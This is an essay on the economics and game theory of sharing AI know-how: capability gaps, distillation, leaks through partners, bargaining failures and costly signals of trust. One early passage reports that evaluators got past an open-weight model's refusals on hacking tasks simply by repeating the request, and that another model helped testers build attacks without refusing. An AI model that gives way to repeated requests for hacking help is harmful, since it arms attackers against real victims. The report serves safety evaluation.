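| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

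It is unclear whether the gap is growing. AISI's estimate for hacking was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 and has since fallen, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from three months to four. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter chip controls and better defences against copying could leave Chinese models nine months behind. It also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on a widely used index, against 65 for the leading American model. A follower can be only a few months behind and still score much lower if the leaders have just made a large improvement.

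AISI thinks the gap also gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed ones. If a project lost control of its weights, defenders would lose that time, and whoever held the copies could strip out the safeguards. Safeguards on open-weight models already do little to stop skilled users. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times. The Decoder reports that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, helped British and American government testers develop attacks without refusing.

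### Why the gap does not measure secrecy

A follower can be slow for reasons other than secrecy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points to computing power, and notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even if a follower understood everything about a new model on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own. A four-month gap would then imply that the secrets lasted only one month. A shortage of chips could explain that month too, so the follower may have known the secrets all along.

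A follower can also catch up without learning how the leader did it, by training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model to copy that model's abilities. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it with Claude. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

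Larger copies perform better. R1 scored 71.5% on a set of difficult science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A company that sells access to its model is therefore sharing some of what its know-how can do, even if it tells its customers nothing about its methods.

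A leading laboratory can also lose a secret through its suppliers, once they sell the same product to another customer. According to the newsletter Interconnects, leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new datasets and training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), and laboratories behind them buy the same products later for much less.

Sometimes a follower needs only to know that something is possible. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and several other laboratories produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Knowing what a system can do, even without knowing how it was built, can therefore save a rival much of the work of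 deciding what to try.

The measured gap may also understate the real one. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. A project's unreleased methods may therefore be more advanced than anything its rivals can compare themselves with.

Other leading companies may be a better comparison than open-weight developers. In Epoch AI's scores for spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about 3 points of one another, while open-weight models trailed the frontier by 8 points on average. If a secret is likely to reach another leading company, the project should estimate how soon that company would have found it independently, which might be within a few weeks. But when the leaders are this close, a single method might also change their order, so losing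 a secret can hurt the project even if a rival would soon have found it.

### Safety methods that speed up a rival

A project that shares only its safety methods may still help its rivals, because safety methods other than reinforcement learning from human feedback can also speed up development. A tool that shows why a model is behaving strangely can help developers fix ordinary mistakes. A monitoring system that catches dangerous actions may let a developer give its model more valuable work sooner, even though the model itself is no better.

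In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals is plausibly good. He worries more about sharing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities, because this could tighten the race around the time advanced AI arrives.

Sharing a safety method that also speeds up development can make a rival safer but also help it catch up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and can spend all six on precautions. Each month of precautions lowers its risk of causing a disaster by 2 percentage points, leaving a 6% risk after six months. The leader has an 80% chance of winning, and the rival, which lacks the leader's safety method, would carry a 30% risk if it won. The overall risk is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10.8%.

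Sharing the method would cut the rival's risk to 10%. But if it also sped the rival up by two months, the leader would have only four months for precautions and its own risk would rise to 10%, making the overall risk 10%, slightly lower than before. If the method sped the rival up by three months, the leader's risk would be 12% and the overall risk about 11.6%, so the leader should have kept it private. This example assumes the rival's chance of winning stays the same, although a faster rival would probably win more often.

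The benefit also depends on whether the rival uses the method for safety, since it might adopt only the parts that improve performance. The methods least likely to speed up a rival are those with no commercial value, which it also has the least reason to adopt. A project could address this by sharing such methods with rivals that have already committed to using them, or with a regulator that can require everyone to use them.

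### What happens between firms

Companies in other industries have long had to decide whether to work with possible competitors. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examines when young firms in five American technology industries, studied over 25 years, took investment from established companies that might copy them rather than from safer investors. The young firms were more likely to take the risk when they needed money or manufacturing resources that established companies were especially able to provide, and when they could protect themselves through secrecy or by choosing when to form the relationship.

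AI developers face a similar choice. Anthropic, for example, has taken investment from Amazon and Google, which supply it with computing power and also train their own models. Secrecy may be harder for AI developers than for the firms in the study, because a developer that rents a competitor's machines has to run its most valuable software on them. The study also shows when firms thought the bargain was worth making, but not how often the larger partner later copied them.

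*Exposed* (Pahnke and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to measuring the harm. It examined every relationship over 22 years between venture capital investors and young companies making devices for minimally invasive surgery. Companies that shared an investor with a competitor innovated less. The size of the effect varied with the investor's opportunities and motives to pass information on.

The researchers inferred the leaks from these patterns without observing them directly. Another trait of the companies that shared investors could explain part of the difference. Still, the study suggests that a project should look at who else an outsider works with. An evaluator may examine several competing AI companies, and a data supplier may sell to all of them. The evaluator owns no share of any company, so it has less reason than an investor to favour one, but it may see far more of the technical work.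 Leaked information could also become useful sooner and go out of date faster among AI companies than among medical device companies, whose products take years to develop and test.

*The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances* (Oxley and Sampson, 2004) examines how partners try to prevent leaks, using a sample of international research alliances involving electronics and telecommunications equipment companies. Partners that competed directly tended to limit the alliance to activities that required little sharing of knowledge. A jointly owned company, which gives each partner some control over the work, did not seem to protect them enough for a broader alliance.

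This is the same choice as limiting access in the earlier example, and it suggests that firms with money at stake often prefer a narrow arrangement to none. The study looked only at what partners chose to do together, so it does not prove that narrow alliances leak less. Limits may also be harder to set in AI. Two electronics companies can work on one component and keep the rest of their products separate, but a general training method can improve almost everything a model does.

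There is less evidence from AI itself. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The three lead facilitators recalled the theft of model weights or algorithms as one of the most common events. Players don't risk prison or their company's money, so the games are better evidence of what people expect in a race than of how often theft occurs.

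A project loses less by sharing a secret that a rival might have stolen anyway. Suppose a method is worth 100 units to the project while it stays secret, and there is a 30% chance that a rival would soon steal it. The expected loss from giving the method to an outsider who betrays the project falls from 100 units to 70, and the trust threshold for full access falls from 0.71 to 0.64. But sharing the method also gives thieves a second place to steal it from, so part of that reduction disappears if the outsider's security is worse than the project's.

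## Why can two sides that would both gain still fail to agree?

A project can use the trust threshold to judge whether a particular offer is worth the risk, but the two sides still have to settle the terms. Negotiations can fail even when some set of terms would leave both better off. This can happen because each side hides something the other needs to know. It can also happen when both know everything that matters, because they know one of them will want to change the deal later.

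### When the keenest applicant is the most dangerous

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) offered an explanation for why a car loses so much of its value as soon as it leaves the showroom. Its owner gradually learns whether it is good or bad (a "lemon"), but buyers cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they tend to keep them, and most of the cars on sale are lemons.

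The market can even disappear. Suppose the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so both sides could gain from a sale. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth only 0.75 to a buyer on average. At any other price, the cars for sale are also worth less to a buyer on average than they cost, so nobody buys one.

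Insurance is closer to the project's situation, because the applicant knows more than the insurer who sets the price. Akerlof used this gap in knowledge to explain why Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance. If an insurer raises its premium to cover older people's costs, the healthiest drop out, and the average cost of insuring those who remain rises again.

An access fee can drive honest outsiders away in the same way, as in the earlier example with ten parties. In another example, outsiders differ in how much harm they would do by misusing what they learn, with every level from 0 to 100 equally likely. Each gains 10 units from honest work, plus 0.8 units for every unit of harm it does to the project.

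| Fee | Who applies | Average harm | Project's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Everyone | 50 | −40 |
| 50 | Outsiders that would do at least 50 units of harm | 75 | −25 |
| 90 | Only the very worst | 100 | −10 |

No fee covers the harm. Yet the half of outsiders that would do less than 50 units of harm would gain more from access than the project would lose, but the project cannot tell which outsiders those are.

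According to a textbook Akerlof quotes, health insurers tend to look more closely at people who apply without being approached by an agent. A project could likewise choose whom to approach instead of waiting for applications, or draw on a group that somebody has already selected for another reason. Group insurance works partly in this way, since people generally have to be fit enough to hold the job that provides it. A patient enemy could still join the right group in advance.

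Eagerness for access is a bad sign only if misuse is the main reason some outsiders want it more than others. A safety evaluator may be eager because it cares about the result, and a customer because it has a profitable product in mind. If the benefits of legitimate use varied more between outsiders than the gains from misuse, a high fee could attract mainly good partners.

### Why both sides misstate what a deal is worth

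A project and an outsider may fail to agree on a price for access even if the project is certain the outsider is honest. The outsider knows its benefit from access, v, and the project knows its cost of granting access, c, which includes staff time and the risk of accidental leaks. Both would gain from any price between c and v, but neither wants to reveal its own figure.

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a simple procedure in which a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed offer. In the version economists usually call a double auction, they trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, and the price is the midpoint of the two offers.

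Suppose the outsider's benefit v and the project's cost c are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If the project always asked for exactly its cost, an outsider with a benefit of 60 could bid 60 and get a deal 60% of the time at an average price of 45, for an expected gain of 9. If it bid 40, it would get a deal 40% of the time at an average price of 30, for an expected gain of 12. So the outsider bids less than access is worth to it, and the project has the same reason to ask for more than its cost.

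In Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, a project with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 25, and an outsider with benefit v bids 2v/3 + 8⅓. The bid reaches the asking price only if v exceeds c by at least 25. With a benefit of 80 and a cost of 40, the outsider bids about 62, the project asks for about 52, and they agree on 57. With a benefit of 60 and a cost of 45, the outsider bids about 48, the project asks for 55, and they miss a deal that would have given them 15 units to share.

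People seem to bargain much like this. In two experiments reported in *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), individual buyers and sellers each bargained for 50 rounds, and their offers fit this kind of equilibrium well.

Better bargaining rules would not solve the problem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller with a single item and one possible buyer. Each knows its own valuation but not the other's. The two valuations are independent, and each could fall anywhere within its own range, with the two ranges overlapping. Both sides care only about their average gain in money, either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the two sides trade whenever the buyer values the item more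 than the seller does, and only then.

The proof covers every possible procedure because it uses the revelation principle. Whatever the rules of a negotiation, one can imagine a mediator who privately asks each side for its true valuation and then makes the moves that side would have made. If a side could gain by lying to this mediator, its original strategy could not have been its best one. The proof therefore only needs to establish what a mediator could achieve while giving both sides a reason to be honest.

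A mediator who wants every worthwhile deal to go ahead could set the outsider's price independently of the benefit the outsider reports, so that the outsider gains nothing by understating it. The natural price is the lowest benefit the outsider could have reported and still secured the deal, which is the project's cost. By the same reasoning, the mediator pays the project an amount equal to the outsider's benefit. With a benefit of 60 and a cost of 45, the mediator collects 45 and pays out 60, so it must fund the difference of 15, which is the whole gain from the deal. Across all possible pairs, this subsidy averages 16.7 units per negotiation, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no scheme can secure every worthwhile deal with a smaller average subsidy.

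They also show that no unsubsidised procedure can do better than the sealed-offer equilibrium in this example. The two sides do much worse when a broker controls the negotiation and wants to maximise its own profit.

| Arrangement | Smallest gain that produces a deal | How often they agree | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal | Any gain at all | 50% | 100% |
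| Sealed offers | 25 | 28% | 84% |
| Profit-seeking broker | 50 | 12.5% | 50%, of which the broker keeps half |

Sealed offers lose 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the value, because the lost deals are the least valuable. The loss matters more to a project whose costs are usually close to the outsider's benefits, since nearly all of its deals are the kind that fail.

A project can avoid haggling by offering a package whose cost is clearly below its value to outsiders. If everyone knows that a limited form of access costs the project at most 30 units and is worth at least 30 to any outsider, a fixed price of 30 always works. A fixed price can work even when the ranges of possible costs and values overlap. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a price of 2 secures every worthwhile deal. A fixed price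 no longer does this once the values in between are also possible.

The theorem also depends on how the two sides value money. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can reach every worthwhile deal if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what a deal is worth to them. Figueroa (2026) observes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that payments are central to most negotiations over several things at once, such as patent portfolios. Some outside evaluators may have no money to offer, and would have to bargain over what they may see and publish instead.

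The assumption that v and c are independent is doubtful when the outsider is a rival, because the method that would help a rival most is often the one that would hurt the project most to share. The project can then learn something about its own cost from the rival's bid, and a high bid is a warning, as it was with the access fee.

### What each side can learn by talking

The two sides could try to avoid all this by describing their positions before they bargain. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models how an informed party communicates through cheap talk, meaning statements that can be made freely and that the listener cannot check. In the model, the speaker in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and talk becomes more informative as the two sides' interests become more alike.

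Suppose an evaluator knows how much access its work requires, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely. The project wants to grant exactly that amount, but the evaluator wants 10 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the access it wants and the access granted. If the project believed exact figures, an evaluator that needed 40 would ask for 50, so the project cannot trust exact figures.

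It can still believe an answer of "a little" or "a lot" if it grants 15 for the first and 65 for the second. An evaluator that needs 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Evaluators that need less than 30 therefore prefer to say "a little", and they need 15 on average, while those that need more prefer to say "a lot", and they need 65 on average.

If the evaluator wanted only 5 more than it needed, the project could learn from its statements whether its need was below 13, between 13 and 47, or above 47. If it wanted at least 25 more than it needed, nothing it said would help the project. The same is true when a project asks an outsider whether it is friendly.

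The situation changes when an outsider can prove how secure it is. Suppose an independent auditor has given it a security score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely, and the outsider can hide the score but cannot alter it. If it says nothing, the project might at first assume a score of 3, the average. Outsiders with a 4 or 5 would then show their scores. The average among those that stayed silent would fall to 2, so outsiders with a 3 would show theirs too. Eventually only outsiders with a 1 would have nothing to gain by showing their score, and the project could treat silence as a 1.

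Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this line of research to Milgrom and to Grossman's work of the same year. Milgrom's result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell that something is missing.

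Outsiders often lose something by disclosing information in a sensitive project, because proving a claim can give away the secret behind it, as in Arrow's paradox. Suppose proving a score made an outsider lose the equivalent of 1.5 points. Outsiders with a 1, 2 or 3 could then all stay silent, and the project would treat them all as having a 2. An outsider with a 3 would be left with only 1.5 if it proved its score, so it stays silent and accepts being underrated.

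Missing evidence is also hard to detect. Suppose half of all outsiders have never had an audit and cannot prove it. Audited outsiders who scored 1 or 2 can then hide among them by staying silent, and the average score among all silent outsiders is about 2.6. The project therefore overrates the poor outsiders and slightly underrates those without an audit.

The inference from silence also fails if the listener does not know which answer the speaker would want to hide. A project that keeps quiet about its capability level may be weak and trying to protect its bargaining position, or far ahead and trying not to alarm its rivals. A rival that wants to assume the worst therefore does not know which to assume.

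### Why bluffing can defeat a bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when they could divide what they are fighting over and avoid the losses of war. In his example, two sides can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each side, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

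If each side were certain of victory, it would demand at least $80 and no division would satisfy both. But they cannot both be right, and they could correct the mistake by comparing what they know. Fearon therefore argues that ignorance alone cannot explain a war, and that the two sides must also have some reason to withhold or misstate their information. A state has a reason to exaggerate its strength because looking strong lets it demand better terms. It may also hide real strengths that would be less useful in a war if its enemy knew about them.

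Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but the Russian government was confident of winning and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. Its chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Fearon thinks the Japanese might have revealed what they knew if doing so could have made the Russians less confident of winning. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan.

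A negotiator who expects bluffing still has to decide how much to offer. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, because a more generous offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for the side that makes it. Suppose a joint venture is worth 100, and the project would get 30 without it. The project thinks there is a 60% chance that the outsider would get 10 without a deal, and a 40% chance that it would get 40.

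If the project makes a single final offer of 40, the outsider accepts in either case and the project keeps 60. If it offers 10, the outsider accepts only 60% of the time. The project gets 90 if the outsider accepts and 30 if not, for an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66. The project therefore makes the low offer and loses the deal 40% of the time, even though a deal could always have benefited both sides. An outsider with a fallback of 40 could say so, but one with a fallback of 10 would claim the same fallback, so the project can't tell them apart by asking.

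### A deal that both sides know will not last

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem. A state that is losing power may attack a rising rival now to avoid the terms it would have to accept once the rival was stronger. The rising state would gladly promise to remain moderate, but nobody can hold it to the promise.

Sharing know-how can shift power between a project and an outsider in the same way. Suppose the same joint venture is worth 100, and both sides know that the project's fallback is worth 30 and the outsider's is worth 10. That leaves a surplus of 60. If they split the surplus equally, each gets 30 on top of its fallback, so the project ends up with 60 and the outsider with 40.

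The project must hand over its know-how at the start of the venture. The outsider could then leave and earn 60 alone, while the project would have nothing valuable left to sell, so the outsider can insist on a new division of the gains.

| | Project's fallback | Outsider's fallback | Surplus | Project gets | Outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the know-how passes | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
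| After the know-how passes | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

The project foresees ending up with 20, less than the 30 it can get alone, so it refuses. The two sides finish with 40 between them instead of 100. The outsider gets 10, when it could have had 40 if it had been able to bind itself.

This can happen without malice, so thinking better of the outsider's motives would help only if the project believed the outsider would pass up profit it could make.

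If the two sides split the surplus equally, the project gets 50 plus half the difference between its own fallback and the outsider's. It will therefore agree as long as sharing leaves the outsider's fallback no more than 40 above its own. If the project held back enough know-how to keep the outsider's fallback after sharing to 30, it would expect 35 and accept, even if its own fallback fell to 0. This assumes that the venture would still be worth 100 without that know-how.

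The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build superintelligence. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state succeeds. The commitment problem would be unusually severe if the winner became so powerful that nobody could enforce an earlier agreement against it. If several states remained close in capability, each would keep some means of punishing a breach.

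### What it takes to rescue a deal

In the joint venture, the outsider could pay the project before receiving the know-how. The project needs at least 10 to make up for ending with 20 instead of 30. The outsider would pay up to 70, because its final share rises from 10 to 80. A payment of 40 would restore the original division of 60 and 40. But the outsider must have the money and trust that the know-how is as good as the project claims. A payment also helps little if the project's main concern is that a reckless rival might get ahead.

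They could instead divide the know-how into ten equal parts, with a payment of 4 before each. Handing over each part reduces the project's eventual share by 4, so neither side ever has much to gain by walking away with the latest payment or part. This works only if the know-how can be split into parts that are useful separately, which isn't possible when a single idea makes everything else obvious.

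If both sides have something worth learning, they could also exchange know-how simultaneously. Suppose the outsider's know-how changes the later fallbacks to 30 for the project and 40 for the outsider. The project would then expect 45 and agree. But each side has to know that what it receives is genuine, and two secrets of similar value may be hard to find when one developer is well ahead. The exchange also makes both sides more capable, which could increase the danger to everyone else.

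Tying payment to outcomes helps when intentions are hidden. Akerlof points out that a guarantee moves the risk of a bad product from the buyer to the seller, who knows more about the product. In the access fee example, the project could drop the fee and make each outsider pay for the harm it does. An outsider would then gain 10 from honest work and lose 0.2 for every unit of harm, so those that would do more than 50 units would stay away. The outsiders that applied would be exactly those whose gain from access exceeded the harm they did, and they would also have a reason to do less harm.

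Penalizing misuse works only if the project can detect a leak and trace it to the right outsider. If it caught only half of the harm, outsiders would again gain from misuse, so all of them would apply, and the worst would be the most eager. Doubling the penalty would restore the right incentives if the outsider could afford it, but a small evaluator could never pay for the loss of a leading model's weights. A very large penalty might also deter honest outsiders who worry about accidents.

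A mediator can compare the two sides' private figures without passing them on. But it has to put in money to secure every worthwhile deal, and a broker working for its own profit would block many deals. A government might have reason to pay if the public would benefit from a safety evaluation that neither side valued enough. Work cited in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* finds that bargaining loses less of the possible gain when there are many buyers and sellers. A project could invite several evaluators to compete, but it might have to tell each of them enough to make a sensible bid.

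None of this lets a mediator enforce the deal afterwards. Enforcement takes a court or another body that can impose a penalty larger than the gain from breaking the agreement. In the joint venture, the outsider gains 40 by renegotiating, so the penalty would have to be more than 40.

The prospect of future business can sometimes enforce an agreement in place of a court, as it probably did for the shipowner who borrowed from Hambros. Fearon warns that this fails when one betrayal can remove the victim for good. He compares it to two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can rely on punishing the other later, because whoever is shot first will be dead.

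## How can an outsider show that it means well?

An outsider that means well has good reason to prove it, because the project would share more if it trusted the outsider more. Stating its good intentions is not enough, since a hostile outsider could say the same. The outsider needs to send a costly signal, meaning an act that is worthwhile for a cooperative party but not for a hostile one.

### What a signal has to cost

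Suppose access is worth B to a cooperative outsider and H to a hostile one. The project admits anyone who first takes on a set burden, such as a year of unpaid work on its safety tests. A cooperative outsider will do this if the burden is no greater than B, and a hostile one will stay away if it is greater than H. If B is 50 and H is 30, a burden of 40 would draw in the cooperative outsider and keep the hostile one away.

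But a hostile outsider often values access more, because it can use what it steals as well as what it earns honestly. Suppose access is worth 30 to the cooperative outsider (B) and 80 to the hostile one (H). No signal that costs both the same can keep out only the hostile one. A cost of 40, for example, would drive away the cooperative outsider and admit the hostile one, which is why the access fee failed. The signal has to cost the hostile outsider more than 80 and the cooperative one no more than 30.

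Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a dishonest sender must lose something by sending a signal of good intentions, but an honest sender need not. For example, a project could ask outsiders to sign a contract not to build a competing model for three years. A rival would lose its main business by signing, while a safety evaluator with no plans to build such a model would lose nothing. The contract would not stop an evaluator that secretly worked for a rival, since the rival would build the model.

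### How taking a risk can reveal intentions

Kydd studied how two states that distrust each other can use costly signals to reassure each other, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a 2005 book. In the model, each state is either cooperative or hostile, and neither knows which the other is. In each of two rounds, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs, in units of a third of a dollar, that Yoder and Haynes (2020) used in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, an experimental test of the model.

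| | Both cooperate | It defects, the other cooperates | Both defect | It cooperates, the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative state | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile state | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If there were only one round, a cooperative state would gain 1 by cooperating with a cooperative partner and lose 1 by cooperating with a hostile one. It would therefore cooperate only if p, the probability that its partner is cooperative, were at least 0.5.

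With two rounds, a cooperative state needs less trust in the other state to risk cooperating. Suppose the probability p that the other state is cooperative is one third, and both rounds matter equally. By cooperating in the first round, a cooperative state has a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 and a two-in-three chance of losing 1, so it expects to lose 0.33. But if the other state is also cooperative, both will cooperate in the second round and get 3 instead of 1. This adds 0.67 on average, which is more than the expected loss.

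A hostile state that cooperated in the first round would get 1 less, whatever the other state did. It could then fool a cooperative partner in the second round and get 3 instead of 1, but that gain is also worth only 0.67 on average. Pretending therefore loses more than it gains, so the hostile state defects at once and reveals itself. Both kinds of state can suffer equally from being betrayed, but only the hostile kind gives up a chance to profit from betrayal when it cooperates.

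The first round has to matter enough compared with the second, but not too much. If it mattered half as much, the hostile state would give up only 0.5 to gain 0.67, so it would pretend. If it mattered three times as much, the cooperative state would expect to lose 1 to gain 0.67, so it would not take the risk. With these payoffs and p below 0.5, the signal works when the first round is between 2p and 2p/(1 − 2p) times as important as the second. That range is 0.67 to 2 when p is one third, but only 0.20 to 0.25 when p is 0.1.

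Kydd concluded that cooperative states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. But the formula shows that very distrustful states have only a narrow range of suitable steps, and real states cannot measure the stakes this precisely. Kydd applied the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops without waiting for a treaty. A government that still hoped to invade Western Europe would have given up much more by making this cut than a government with no such hope.

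Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for money. A computer told each player which kind of state they were and how likely their partner was to be cooperative. The signal worked as Kydd predicted. Among players who cooperated in the first round, fewer than 60% were really cooperative when that round was worth a fifth of the second, compared with nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much as the second.

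But far fewer players reached agreement than the model predicts. Under the model, two cooperative players should always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust. Even in the most successful combination, they did so only 54% of the time. With low initial trust and middling stakes, they failed to do so 60% to 80% of the time. Cooperative players defected in 43% of the first rounds in which they should have cooperated, and the players who defected this way were worse at judging their partners. A project should therefore be slow to treat an outsider's caution as a sign of hostility, because many well-meaning people refuse risks that would have benefited them.

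### What a test is worth

A project can also set its own test, such as a background check or a trial task that offers an easy chance to cheat. In the earlier example, p is 0.6, and full access gains 40 if the outsider is cooperative or loses 100 if it is hostile. Suppose 90% of cooperative outsiders pass the test and 20% of hostile ones do. Out of 100 outsiders, 54 cooperative and 8 hostile ones pass, so passing raises p to 54/62, or 0.87. Giving full access to those that pass and refusing the rest is worth 0.54 × 40 − 0.08 × 100, or +13.6. Without the test, full access was worth −16 and limited access +7.

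The value falls quickly if hostile outsiders learn how to pass.

| Hostile outsiders that pass | p after a pass | Full access after a pass | Limited access after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.87 | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| 40% | 0.77 | +5.6 | +10.3 |
| 60% | 0.69 | −2.4 | +8.7 |

Full access is the better reward for passing the test only if fewer than about a quarter of hostile outsiders pass. That share is likely to rise if a project reuses the test for years or publishes it. Limited access is a much less sensitive reward to hostile outsiders passing. Even if 60% of them pass, using the test is slightly better than giving everyone limited access.

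Making the test harder can also backfire. If 5% of hostile outsiders and half of the cooperative ones passed, p would rise to 0.94 after a pass, but full access would be worth just +10 because the project would turn away too many cooperative outsiders.

### Leaving something valuable as security

Kings once handed over relatives as hostages to guarantee a treaty. Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applied the idea to business. A firm can make its promise believable by giving its partner something the firm will lose if it breaks the deal.

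An outsider can show that it means well by posting a refundable deposit, or bond. Suppose access is worth 30 to a cooperative outsider and 80 to a hostile one, and each has to deposit 100, which it forfeits if the project blames it for misuse. The project catches 90% of misuse and wrongly blames a cooperative outsider 5% of the time. The hostile outsider would expect to lose 90, more than it could gain, so it stays away. The cooperative one expects to lose 5 and comes out 25 ahead. A bond can therefore work even when a fee would not, because the cooperative outsider usually gets its money back.

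Yoder draws the same distinction for states, between tying hands and sinking costs. A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss if it breaks its word, so an honest state loses nothing. It sinks costs when it accepts a loss at the start, whatever it does later, for example by giving up weapons it might need against someone else.

Whoever holds the hostage may be tempted to keep it. A project that could keep a deposit of 100 might accuse an innocent evaluator, and an evaluator that foresaw this would not pay. The best hostage is therefore valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should offer the less beautiful one, because her captor would have less reason to keep her. An independent third party could also hold the deposit and judge any dispute.

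An evaluator without much money can stake its reputation instead. If every AI company would shut it out for leaking, it has more to lose with each new client. This works only if the other companies hear about the leak and believe the accusation, which they may not do when the accuser is a company that the evaluator has just criticised.

### Starting small

A project that can't find a good test or hostage can still start by sharing something minor, then share more if that goes well. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who jointly choose the stakes of their relationship while each decides whether to cooperate or betray. The stakes start low and grow. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002), hostile partners reveal themselves quickly, and cooperative ones can work together however pessimistic they were at first.

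The stakes have to grow slowly enough at each step that a hostile partner would rather cheat now than wait. Suppose an outsider could steal something worth 10 today, and waiting a step would make any later theft worth 20% less to it, perhaps because the project might catch it or cancel the arrangement. If the stakes grow by 20% a step, the next theft is worth 12 × 0.8, or 9.6, so the outsider steals now and the project loses little. If the stakes double, the next theft is worth 20 × 0.8, or 16, so it waits. But at 20% growth, the stakes take 13 steps to go from 10 to 100. With monthly steps, that is over a year, and a race might be over by then.

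Starting small also reveals incompetence. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, studied firms that give a supplier in a developing country a trial order to find out whether it could manage a large one. A trial may expose carelessness even better than malice, because an outsider can delay deliberate harm until it has full access but can't delay careless mistakes, such as losing laptops.

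### The patient enemy

A spy can choose when to do harm. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy of the person relying on the advice. The enemy gives honest advice while little is at stake, so that he will be believed when a lie will do the most damage. Yoder sees a similar problem with states that are growing stronger. A hostile one has good reason to behave well until others can no longer hold it back. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether China's cooperation reflected its real aims or its need to keep growing undisturbed.

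In the running example, suppose the project gives an outsider limited access for one period and full access for the next, unless the outsider betrays it in the first. If hostile outsiders all betray the project in the first period, that period is worth 7 on average and the second is worth 24, for a total of 31. If they all wait until the second period, the first is worth 25 because everybody behaves well, but the second is worth −16, and the total falls to 9.

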